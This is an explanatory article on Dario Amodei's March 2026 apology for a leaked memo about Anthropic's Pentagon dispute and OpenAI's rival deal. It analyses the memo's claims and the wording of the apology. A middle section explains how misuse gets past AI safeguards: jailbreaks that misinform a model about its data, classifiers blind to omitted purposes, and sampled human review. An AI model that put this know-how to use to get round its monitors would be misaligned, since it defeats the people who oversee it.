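# Dario Amodei's March 2026 apology for his leaked memo on the Pentagon and OpenAI

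## The dispute behind the apology, 26 February to 6 March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, publicly apologised for a message he had written to his staff six days earlier. The message was about 1,600 words long and attacked the Trump administration, the US Department of War and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The technology news site The Information had published it the day before the apology. The press mostly calls the message a memo, but Amodei calls it a "post" because he wrote it on the workplace chat service Slack.

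Amodei wrote the memo on Friday 27 February, the day the government announced that it would stop using Anthropic's products and treat the company as a national security risk. The announcement grew out of a months-long dispute over two things that Anthropic would not let the military do with its software.

### Anthropic's work for the Pentagon

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are former colleagues who became fierce rivals after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a large language model. Such models learn the patterns of language from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks with other software. Amodei also campaigns for AI safety. In January 2026 he published a long essay that warned about, among other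 things, the use of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The company had still taken on military work. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the summary of undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has used since September 2025) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

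Anthropic's usage policy for Claude was looser for the military than for ordinary customers, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model.

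### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses", so that Anthropic would set no limits beyond the law. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, required such a clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. These are the "two exceptions", or red lines, in the dispute.

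Amodei objected to a contract for all lawful uses because it would permit forms of surveillance that are already legal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. He also objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, because today's models are too unreliable to run them. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

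Defence officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of rushing autonomous weapons into use. They said they objected to the exceptions because a private company would be dictating how the government may use AI for national security, and they feared that Anthropic would start raising questions about its technology at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later gave the US District Court two reasons for this fear. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. Anthropic denies that it would have interfered, and both sides agree that Amodei told the department before the rupture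 that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

Amodei met Hegseth for talks on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

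Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday 26 February, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. But he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its own contractors. He promised to help with a smooth handover if it replaced Anthropic.

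Michael answered on X by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to personally control the US military, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. Altman told OpenAI's staff that evening that his company shared Anthropic's red lines and that he was looking for his own deal with the Pentagon.

### Friday 27 February

Anthropic received new contract language from the department overnight. A spokesperson told Nolan that the language made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, because the compromise wording came with legal phrases that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

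At 3:47 p.m. in Washington, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" in trying to strong-arm the Department of War. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it, like the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

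Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later, at 5:14 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026). He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and said that its true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) observed in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited any legal authority.

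Anthropic replied the same day that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would challenge any designation in court.

That night OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon for the military's classified network. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* carried Altman's post on X, which began "Tonight, we reached an agreement". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) is timestamped 10:12 p.m. in Washington, so the announcement had come by then.

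Altman said that the department agreed with OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, and that the two sides had put both into the contract. But the contract also let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is nearly the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI explained its position on Saturday in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and with its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI believed this protected the red lines better than Anthropic's original contract had. It also said that it had told the government not to designate Anthropic and had asked for the same terms to be open to every AI company. OpenAI added further wording on surveillance on 2 March. Amodei had already written his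 memo by the time Saturday's explanation appeared.

### What the designation covers

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Secretary of War exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Congress created this power in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left the military's networks open to attack. The law, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, addresses the risk that an adversary could sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, for military command or as part of a weapon. Before using the power, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures would not be enough, and notify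 Congress.

Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had ever received such a designation. Michael argued in an internal memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic met the definition because it was seeking an "operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires. This argument is a stretch, because the statute is about covert tampering and Anthropic had stated its terms openly in a negotiation.

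Hegseth's post went much further than section 3252 does. If a manufacturer uses Claude both in a military command system and to draft invoices for civilian customers, the statute lets the department make it remove Claude from the command system. Hegseth's post would have required the firm to end all dealings with Anthropic or lose the military as a customer. Read literally, the ban would even have applied to Amazon, which provides cloud services to the government and owns at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic told customers that Friday that he had no authority to impose such a ban, and that a designation could only affect the use of Claude on Department of War contracts.

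The formal papers supported Anthropic's position. The company received two letters from the department on 4 March, both dated 3 March. In the first, issued under section 3252, Hegseth limited the designation to the use of Anthropic's products in the department's "covered systems", meaning national security systems. The second, issued under section 4713 of title 41, covered a broader range of information technology, but again only in the department's own procurement. Neither letter repeated the ban on all commercial activity. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the statement containing his apology, Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

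The wider threat still did damage. The US District Court found that more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. Hegseth never withdrew the post, although government lawyers conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on all business. The department also read its own powers broadly, and on 5 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of its systems within 180 days. The courts have since split. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the section 3252 designation in August and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September.

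When Amodei wrote the memo, he had only the two social media posts to go by. As worded, they threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also served the military. The letters, which were narrower in scope, reached him five days later.

### The order of events

Amodei sent the memo to employees on 27 February, according to the US District Court, which agrees with his remark on 5 March that he had written it "six days ago". Some news reports date the memo to 4 March, when The Information published it. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) lists two designation papers dated 3 March: a notice under section 4713, which it received on 4 March, and a determination, which it did not receive until 19 March.

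- **27 February (Friday):** Trump and Hegseth announce the measures against Anthropic, OpenAI announces its deal, and Amodei writes the memo.
- **3 March (Tuesday):** Hegseth signs the determination that formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **4 March (Wednesday):** Anthropic receives the letters, and The Information publishes the leaked memo.
- **5 March (Thursday):** Amodei apologises in writing, in a statement on Anthropic's website.
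- **5 to 6 March:** Amodei apologises again, in a filmed interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist.

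## What the memo said, who received it and how it leaked

Most of the memo is about OpenAI. Amodei wanted to rebut what Sam Altman had been telling the public and OpenAI's employees about the Pentagon deal. In one paragraph, he explained why he thought the Trump administration disliked Anthropic. The Information published the full text on 4 March, and other outlets have mostly quoted from it.

In the memo, Amodei mixed insults with accusations of lying, guesses about people's motives, and technical and factual claims about software and contracts. An apology for tone can make up for the insults, but it doesn't settle whether Altman lied or whether a safeguard works.

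### Insults

Amodei wrote of OpenAI's employees that "due to selection effects, they're sort of a gullible bunch". He presumably meant that the people most suspicious of Altman had already left, some for Anthropic, so those who remained were more inclined to believe him. He also called OpenAI's supporters on X "Twitter morons", according to Fortune (2026).

"Gullible" poorly described at least the more vocal OpenAI employees. OpenAI strengthened its contract on 2 March after a backlash from its own staff and the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. One OpenAI researcher, giving his personal opinion in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), wrote that if some company had to work on weapons or spying, he would prefer it not to be his own, and that he wished the deal had come about under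 different circumstances. He published this the day before the memo leaked, so he was not answering Amodei.

The phrase "dictator-style praise" caused the most trouble in Washington. Amodei said Altman had given Trump such praise and Anthropic had not. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, summarised this as "calling Trump a petty dictator". That goes further than Amodei's words, which describe the flattery and clearly imply the insult to Trump but do not state it.

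### Accusations of dishonesty

Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are", and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting", Fortune (2026) reported. The two men were already on bad terms. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, they stood side by side but did not hold hands when everyone else on stage did, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

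NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* reports that Amodei accused Altman of posing as a peacemaker. Altman had told his staff on Thursday that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and by Friday night he had agreed to a contract for "all lawful purposes". Amodei concluded that Altman wanted to weaken public support for Anthropic and so make it "more possible for the admin to punish us". He also denied that the department had ever offered Anthropic the terms OpenAI accepted, and wrote that it had turned Anthropic down when it asked for some of them.

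The accusation about Altman's intentions is the weaker of the two. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation, and says it asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic. Amodei's evidence of a plan to harm Anthropic seems to have been mostly the timing, though someone who already distrusted Altman could call OpenAI's objection and request more posturing. Altman later said the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", admitting haste but not deceit.

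Amodei's claim about the terms was better supported. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the department had offered Anthropic a draft that week with some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set those restrictions aside. It is unclear how similar that draft was to OpenAI's contract. But when Altman announced his deal, he publicly asked the department to "offer these same terms to all AI companies", which would have been an odd request if Anthropic had already seen and refused them.

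### Claims about motive

Amodei listed five "real reasons" why the department and the Trump administration "do not like us":

- Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while "OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot".
- It had not given Trump "dictator-style praise".
- It had supported AI regulation, "which is against their agenda".
- It had "told the truth" about policy issues such as job losses from AI.
- It had "held our red lines with integrity", instead of "colluding with them to produce 'safety theater'", a phrase quoted in Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*.

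"Greg" is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who with his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. Futurism notes that Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024. These donations do not show that the government punished Anthropic for giving nothing, since the department awarded Anthropic the July 2025 agreement even though, by Amodei's account, the company had never donated.

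OpenAI's staff heard a different explanation at a company-wide meeting where Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who lead the company's national security work, both spoke. One of them said that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, including with blog posts that "the department got upset about", according to a source who described the meeting to Fortune (2026). This account also leaked, and it comes from a competitor that was negotiating its own deal. Like Amodei's account, it attributes the hostility partly to his public statements, but the two differ over whether he was at fault for making them.

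Both accounts omit the department's stated reason, that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. The department was still negotiating contract language with Anthropic in the last week, which suggests that politics had not already settled the matter. Political hostility explains the severity of the response better than it explains the dispute itself. The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", which goes beyond objecting to the company's terms of service.

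Amodei also guessed at OpenAI's motives, writing that it took the deal because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* reproduces the quote from TechCrunch. OpenAI said it took the deal because the US military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies.

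Part of Amodei's suspicion came from his dealings with Palantir, the data analysis company through which Anthropic had been serving US agencies. Palantir had offered a machine learning system that would supposedly block certain uses of the model. Amodei wrote that Palantir thought Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, and that "you need to offer them something that placates them" or hides what is happening. This is weak evidence about OpenAI, though. The Decoder reports that a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company does not work with Palantir on its Department of War business.

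### "20% real and 80% safety theater"

In the most substantial part of the memo, Amodei argues that software safeguards cannot enforce the red lines. Altman had promised technical safeguards on Friday night, and OpenAI described them in detail on Saturday. The memo was still secret then, so OpenAI was answering Anthropic's public statements.

Amodei argued that a language model can work only with the text it is given. Suppose an analyst pastes in a table of account numbers showing who messaged whom, and asks for the most influential people in the network. This is ordinary intelligence work if the accounts belong to a foreign militia, but it may be the kind of surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out if they belong to American protesters, and the table can look identical in both cases. Amodei wrote that there is also no way for the model to tell whether customers agreed to hand the data over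 or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways".

The same goes for weapons. If a model ranks a list of possible targets, an officer might check the list before anyone fires, or another program might pass the top entry straight to a drone. Either step comes after the model has produced its answer, so the model cannot detect whether there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who has to approve the action.

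OpenAI's safeguards begin with the model's training. The company promised not to give the department "guardrails off" models, so its models should refuse some requests. Amodei had already argued that refusals are unreliable and that jailbreaks, or ways to make a model ignore its restrictions, are common. A jailbreak can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". For example, an analyst could simply tell the model that the accounts are foreign.

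OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that label requests or answers and can block the ones they flag. OpenAI said its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating these classifiers. But a classifier that reads the same text as the model has no more facts to go on. It may catch a request that openly mentions spying on Americans, but it will probably miss one that leaves that purpose out.

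This is why Amodei put such safeguards at "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", an estimate he limited to military applications. Safety theater means measures that look protective but don't protect much. He granted that the safeguards "don't have zero efficacy". He introduced the percentages as "our general sense" and gave no measurements to support them. According to TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'*, he also wrote that the approaches "mostly do not work". The reasoning is sound but limited. Names, addresses and the wording of a request often reveal whose data it is, so a model can stop careless misuse. It is much less likely to stop a customer who wants to get around it and controls everything it reads.

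OpenAI's other safeguards depend less on what the model can work out. OpenAI said that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". These staff could ask where a dataset came from. Amodei wrote that Anthropic already used engineers in this way, but that they can check only a small fraction of what users ask.

Staff could detect mass surveillance even if they read only a small share of queries. If they read one query in a hundred at random, and the department made a thousand improper queries, the chance of reading none of the improper ones would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. It is harder to know whether the reader would recognise an improper query, and whether the department would let OpenAI's staff see enough to judge. Secrecy rules could make both less likely.

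OpenAI's best argument was that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device itself. Its models run only in the cloud, in data centres, and not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. This restriction works even if the model has no information about its situation. But it does not completely rule out such use, because a drone with a working data link could in principle take its instructions from a model in a data centre. Bloomberg similarly said that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, though they are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong. So OpenAI went too far when it said it was "confident that this cannot happen".

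### What the contracts allowed

Amodei did not trust the legal safeguards either. He wrote that the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons dated from the Biden administration and that Hegseth could change it on his own, so it was not "a real constraint". The policy is also looser than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bloomberg observed that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" was close to that wording and stopped short of Anthropic's red line.

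In response to the worry about changing policies, OpenAI said that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would remain bound by them even if the government later loosened them. The clauses OpenAI published are less clear. One forbids letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but it gives no date. The date of the current directive, 25 January 2023, appears only in the next sentence, which is about testing. A government lawyer could argue that if Hegseth dropped the requirement for human control, the prohibition would no longer apply. OpenAI said that it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but this helps only if the department has actually broken them.

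OpenAI's list of red lines was longer than Anthropic's. Besides mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, it ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. OpenAI also claimed that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies, a plain reference to Anthropic. Each company was accusing the other of offering weaker protection, because OpenAI thought a contractual ban was weak without technical controls and Amodei thought such controls were weak without a ban.

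On the day the memo leaked, outsiders could not have checked who was right. That Wednesday, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the department had given themselves three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

### The clause on "bulk acquired data"

Amodei's most serious factual claim was that, near the end of Anthropic's own negotiations, the department had offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this "the single line in the contract that exactly matched" the scenario that worried Anthropic most, and added, "We found that very suspicious." Anthropic refused to delete the phrase.

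Bulk acquired data includes the commercially available records that Amodei had warned about in public. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in Carpenter v. United States that the government needs a warrant to get a person's location data from a mobile phone company. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, concluded that this ruling did not require a warrant for commercially available data, and bought databases of Americans' phone locations.

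Until recently the volume of such data gave people some protection, because no agency had enough staff to read it all. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a government looking for messages about a dissident. People can evade a keyword search by leaving out the dissident's name, but a language model could read every message for its meaning. It could also give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. This use of AI is currently lawful, which is why the phrase "all lawful uses" worried Amodei.

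Another report, by the journalist Ross Andersen, supports Amodei's account of the talks. Andersen's report, quoted in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, says Anthropic learned on Friday afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to use its AI to analyse bulk data collected from Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and credit card transactions. Anthropic told Hegseth's team that this went too far, and the deal fell apart. Andersen describes the events from Anthropic's side, though, so his information may come from the same people as Amodei's.

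If the department asked for the deletion, Amodei had good reason to worry, but the request does not prove that the department was planning mass surveillance. An agency that already buys commercial data and considers this legal would naturally object to a contract that stopped it from using a new tool on that data. It might also object on principle to any supplier forbidding something the law allows. Neither explanation would have reassured Anthropic, because its complaint was that the law allows too much.

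OpenAI's original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which left open whether analysing purchased data counts as unconstrained monitoring. The wording it added on 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, explicitly including the purchase or use of "commercially acquired" personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. By Monday, then, the department had accepted language from OpenAI on much the same subject as the phrase it had reportedly wanted Anthropic to delete on Friday. It may have given way under public pressure, or it may have found the new wording easier to accept because the clause covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Lawyers told the Financial Times that this could leave room for surveillance that the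 government calls incidental.

### A message to more than 2,000 people

Amodei sent the memo to more than 2,000 employees. He did not intend it for publication, but so many people could read and copy it that he could not count on it staying private.

Amodei had some reason to trust his staff. When Anthropic was a small research group, he thought aloud on Slack and relied on employees to keep what he wrote confidential. Albergotti writes that Amodei kept the habit as the company grew. The technology journalist Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei's long messages to employees "almost never leak", and said he could find only two that had.

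The earlier leaked message dates from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei told his staff that the money would "enrich dictators" but that Anthropic would seek it anyway. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that WIRED had obtained the message, which was also a Slack post. The message was embarrassing because Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. So by February 2026 he knew that a frank post on a sensitive subject could reach the press.

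Two days after the leak, and so with hindsight, Albergotti wrote that the February memo "would no doubt leak" and that there was little need to write it, since everyone at the company already knew from Amodei's public stand how he felt. Amodei might have expected the memo to stay private. If each of 2,000 readers independently had a one in a thousand chance of passing on a given message, about 86% of messages would leak, and Heath's count suggests that Anthropic's employees were far more discreet than that. But he was still taking a risk, because people have less reason to leak an ordinary post about company strategy. This one insulted the president and a famous rival in the middle of the biggest technology story in the country, so a reporter would have wanted it far more.

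OpenAI's internal communications also reached the press that week. Axios had reported Altman's Thursday message to staff, and Fortune had a source at the company-wide meeting.

The memo is harder to regard as purely internal because Amodei wrote it partly to influence OpenAI's employees. Near the end he said that the "attempted spin/gaslighting" was not working very well on the public or the media, who saw Anthropic as "the heroes". His main concern was "how to make sure it doesn't work on OpenAI employees", and he thought it important to "push back" on what Altman was telling them. Anthropic's employees could only do this by repeating his arguments to people outside the company. Amodei may have wanted them to use their own words and more tact, but an employee who showed the post to a friend at OpenAI could have thought this was consistent with its purpose.

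### The denial

In his statement of 5 March, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so" and that "it is not in our interest to escalate this situation". He did not dispute that the post was genuine.

If Anthropic's denial is true, no one gave the memo to The Information on the company's behalf or at its leaders' request. The denial does not rule out an employee acting alone, which is the most likely explanation because Amodei had sent the memo only to employees. One of them probably gave it to a reporter or showed it to someone else who did. By 5 March, a day after publication, Anthropic's leaders could know whether they had authorised the leak, but they could hardly have established what each of more than 2,000 employees had done.

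Amodei's appeal to Anthropic's interests is fairly convincing. The dispute had alarmed many of the business customers who provided about 80% of the company's revenue, and its investors were pressing for a settlement. Amodei had told a Morgan Stanley conference on Tuesday evening that Anthropic and the department had "much more in common than we have differences". Publishing an attack on the president the next day would have undone that work. Although the fight was arguably winning Anthropic admirers, and Claude had risen to the top of Apple's list of free apps, a company that wanted to exploit this would have leaked something more flattering. The memo made Amodei look bitter and insulted the OpenAI employees he hoped to win over.

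The argument shows that Anthropic had no good reason to leak the memo, but it doesn't quite prove that nobody in its leadership did. It also doesn't apply to individual employees, whose interests may have differed from the company's. An employee might have admired the memo and wanted the public to read it, or disliked it and wanted to embarrass Amodei.

No evidence against the denial seems to have emerged since, and nobody appears to have publicly identified the source.

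## The written apology: regret for tone, and what was not withdrawn

Amodei's entire written apology is in one paragraph of six sentences, about 140 words long. One of those sentences denies that Anthropic leaked the memo. The paragraph is the seventh of nine in Anthropic's 5 March statement, "Where things stand with the Department of War", whose title does not mention an apology. It reads like one more item of business because it opens with "I also want to apologize directly".

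### Where the apology comes in the statement

Amodei began with the designation and wrote in the second paragraph that Anthropic saw "no choice but to challenge it in court". He then reassured customers that the department's letter was narrow, and argued that the law behind it exists "to protect the government rather than to punish a supplier". In the fifth paragraph, he described the last few days of talks with the department as productive and said Anthropic was proud of its work for "frontline warfighters". In the sixth, he accepted that operational decisions belong to the military.

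Immediately after the apology, Amodei promised to keep supplying the military with Claude "at nominal cost", with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it. He ended by saying that Anthropic and the department had more in common than differences.

The apology belongs to the conciliatory half of the statement, five paragraphs away from the promise to sue. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* calls the whole text "corporate groveling". That description fits the last two paragraphs much better than the first four, in which Anthropic announces a lawsuit.

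Axios' *Scoop* quotes a copy of the statement that differs slightly from the one on Anthropic's website. In Axios' copy, Amodei did not want troops to lose their tools "in the middle of war", while the published version has "in the middle of major combat operations". Both phrases referred to real fighting, since the Pentagon was using Claude that day to support operations in Iran, according to Axios' source. "Major combat operations" sounds more official and avoids the word "war", which has legal weight because the US constitution gives Congress the power to declare it. Axios may have had an earlier draft, although copying errors could also explain some of the differences. The sentences of apology that Axios quotes differ only by a comma and two hyphens, so if Anthropic did revise the statement late, it seems to have changed the military passage and left the wording of the apology alone.

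### The six sentences

In the first sentence Amodei apologises for "a post internal to the company" that had leaked the day before. This is his broadest wording, because it covers the whole post, not just its tone. But his paragraph doesn't mention that the post was about OpenAI or that it contained insults. He also says he is apologising "directly" without saying to whom.

The second sentence is the denial of the leak.

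The third is by far the longest, at 54 of the 140 words. Amodei explains that he wrote the post within a few hours of three announcements: Trump's order to remove Anthropic from federal systems, Hegseth's post about the designation, and the deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon, "which even OpenAI later characterized as confusing". The statement mentions OpenAI nowhere else. Amodei had called its staff gullible and its messaging mendacious, but here he cites the company to support his point about how confusing the day was, with a small dig in the word "even".

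The third sentence is also the only one in the apology that names any of the people or organisations he had attacked. It presents Trump, Hegseth, the Pentagon and OpenAI as sources of the bad news that explains the memo, not as parties the memo wronged. The apology does not mention Altman, OpenAI's employees or the supporters Amodei had called morons.

In the fourth sentence, Amodei says that it was "a difficult day for the company" and apologizes "for the tone of the post." This apology is narrower than the one three sentences earlier, and Anthropic is the only party he describes as having suffered.

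The fifth sentence is "It does not reflect my careful or considered views." Here "it" must mean the post, though grammatically it could mean the tone, because the next sentence begins "It was also written six days ago". Amodei then calls the post "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation". An assessment becomes out of date when the situation changes, so he leaves open the possibility that it was right when he made it.

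Amodei uses "I" and "my" in the apology, while most of the statement uses "we". But he never quite says that he wrote the post. He says twice that it "was written", and readers have to infer that he is the author from the apology and the phrase "my careful or considered views".

### Four things an apology can do

People use the word "apology" for several acts that commit a speaker to different things. Suppose a head teacher tells a staff meeting that the caretaker is a crook who has been robbing the school blind. The next day the head teacher could do any of the following:

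- Apologise for tone, which means regretting how one put something. "I shouldn't have been so harsh." The accusation of theft stands.
- Apologise for content, which means regretting having said it at all, however politely. "I shouldn't have accused him in front of everyone." The accusation may still be true.
- Disown a view, which means denying that the words express what one really thinks. "I was angry, and I don't believe he's a thief." This describes the head teacher's beliefs and leaves open what the caretaker did.
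- Retract a claim, which means withdrawing it as false or unsupported. "He took nothing", or "I have no evidence that he took anything."

One way to tell them apart is to imagine the head teacher calmly repeating the accusation a week later. If the apology was for tone, this is consistent with it, and even shows that the head teacher has learned better manners. If the apology was for content, the head teacher repeats the offence but doesn't contradict any earlier statement about the facts. If the head teacher disowned the view or retracted the claim, repeating it requires new evidence or a change of mind.

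Amodei clearly apologised for the memo's tone in the fourth sentence. In the fifth he disowned something, though it is less clear what. His opening apology for "a post" could also cover its content, but he gave no example of anything he should not have said, and none of the six sentences is a plain retraction.

### "Gullible", "lies" and "dictator-style praise"

How much an apology for tone can repair depends on how much of the offence was in the wording, which differs for each of three phrases from the memo.

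Amodei wrote that OpenAI's employees were "sort of a gullible bunch" because of selection effects. Most of the offence is in the word "gullible", so an apology for tone addresses much of it. But it doesn't withdraw the claim about who stays at OpenAI, which Amodei could repeat politely without contradicting his apology. To apologise for the content, he could have said that the head of a company should not judge a competitor's staff in front of 2,000 of his own. He also had grounds to retract the claim. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, critics of the memo pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. Amodei did not mention these letters, which count against the theory that OpenAI's employees believe whatever their own management tells them.

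Amodei described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies", and an apology for tone does almost nothing to withdraw that accusation. To lie is to say something you believe to be false in order to make others believe it, so a politer version, such as "Mr Altman has made statements that he knows to be untrue", would be the same accusation. Amodei did not take it back by saying that the statements were true, that Altman had believed them, or that he himself had no good grounds for thinking otherwise.

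The third phrase comes from the memo's list of reasons why the administration disliked Anthropic: "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)". Changing "dictator-style" to "lavish" would have removed the insult to Trump, but Amodei would still have been saying that the administration was hostile to Anthropic partly because he had not flattered the president. That is a more serious charge than a rude comparison when made against a government that had just declared the company a security risk.

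The Information suggested that Amodei's best hope might be "a full-throated apology", at least for the remark about praise. He apologised the next day but did not name Trump or quote the remark. He may have reasoned that quoting it would spread it further, which is a drawback of the specific apologies that philosophers recommend.

### Did Amodei retract anything?

Nolan wrote that Amodei "walked back" the memo, a phrase that could mean anything from softening it to withdrawing it. The argument that he withdrew nothing goes like this:

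1. To retract a claim, a person has to indicate which claim he means, or say that he means all of them, and withdraw it as false or unsupported.
2. Amodei made three criticisms of the memo: its tone was wrong, it did not reflect his careful or considered views, and it was out of date.
3. None of these implies that a claim in the memo was false or unsupported. A rude sentence can be true, a hasty judgement can be well founded, and an old assessment can have been right at the time.
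4. Nothing in the other eight paragraphs contradicts a particular claim in the memo.
5. So Amodei retracted nothing.

The fourth premise is well supported. Amodei's description of the talks as productive comes closest to contradicting the memo, which had portrayed an administration that disliked Anthropic for political reasons. But officials can hold productive talks with a company they dislike. The statement does not address Altman's honesty, the department's alleged request to delete a clause on bulk data, or whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

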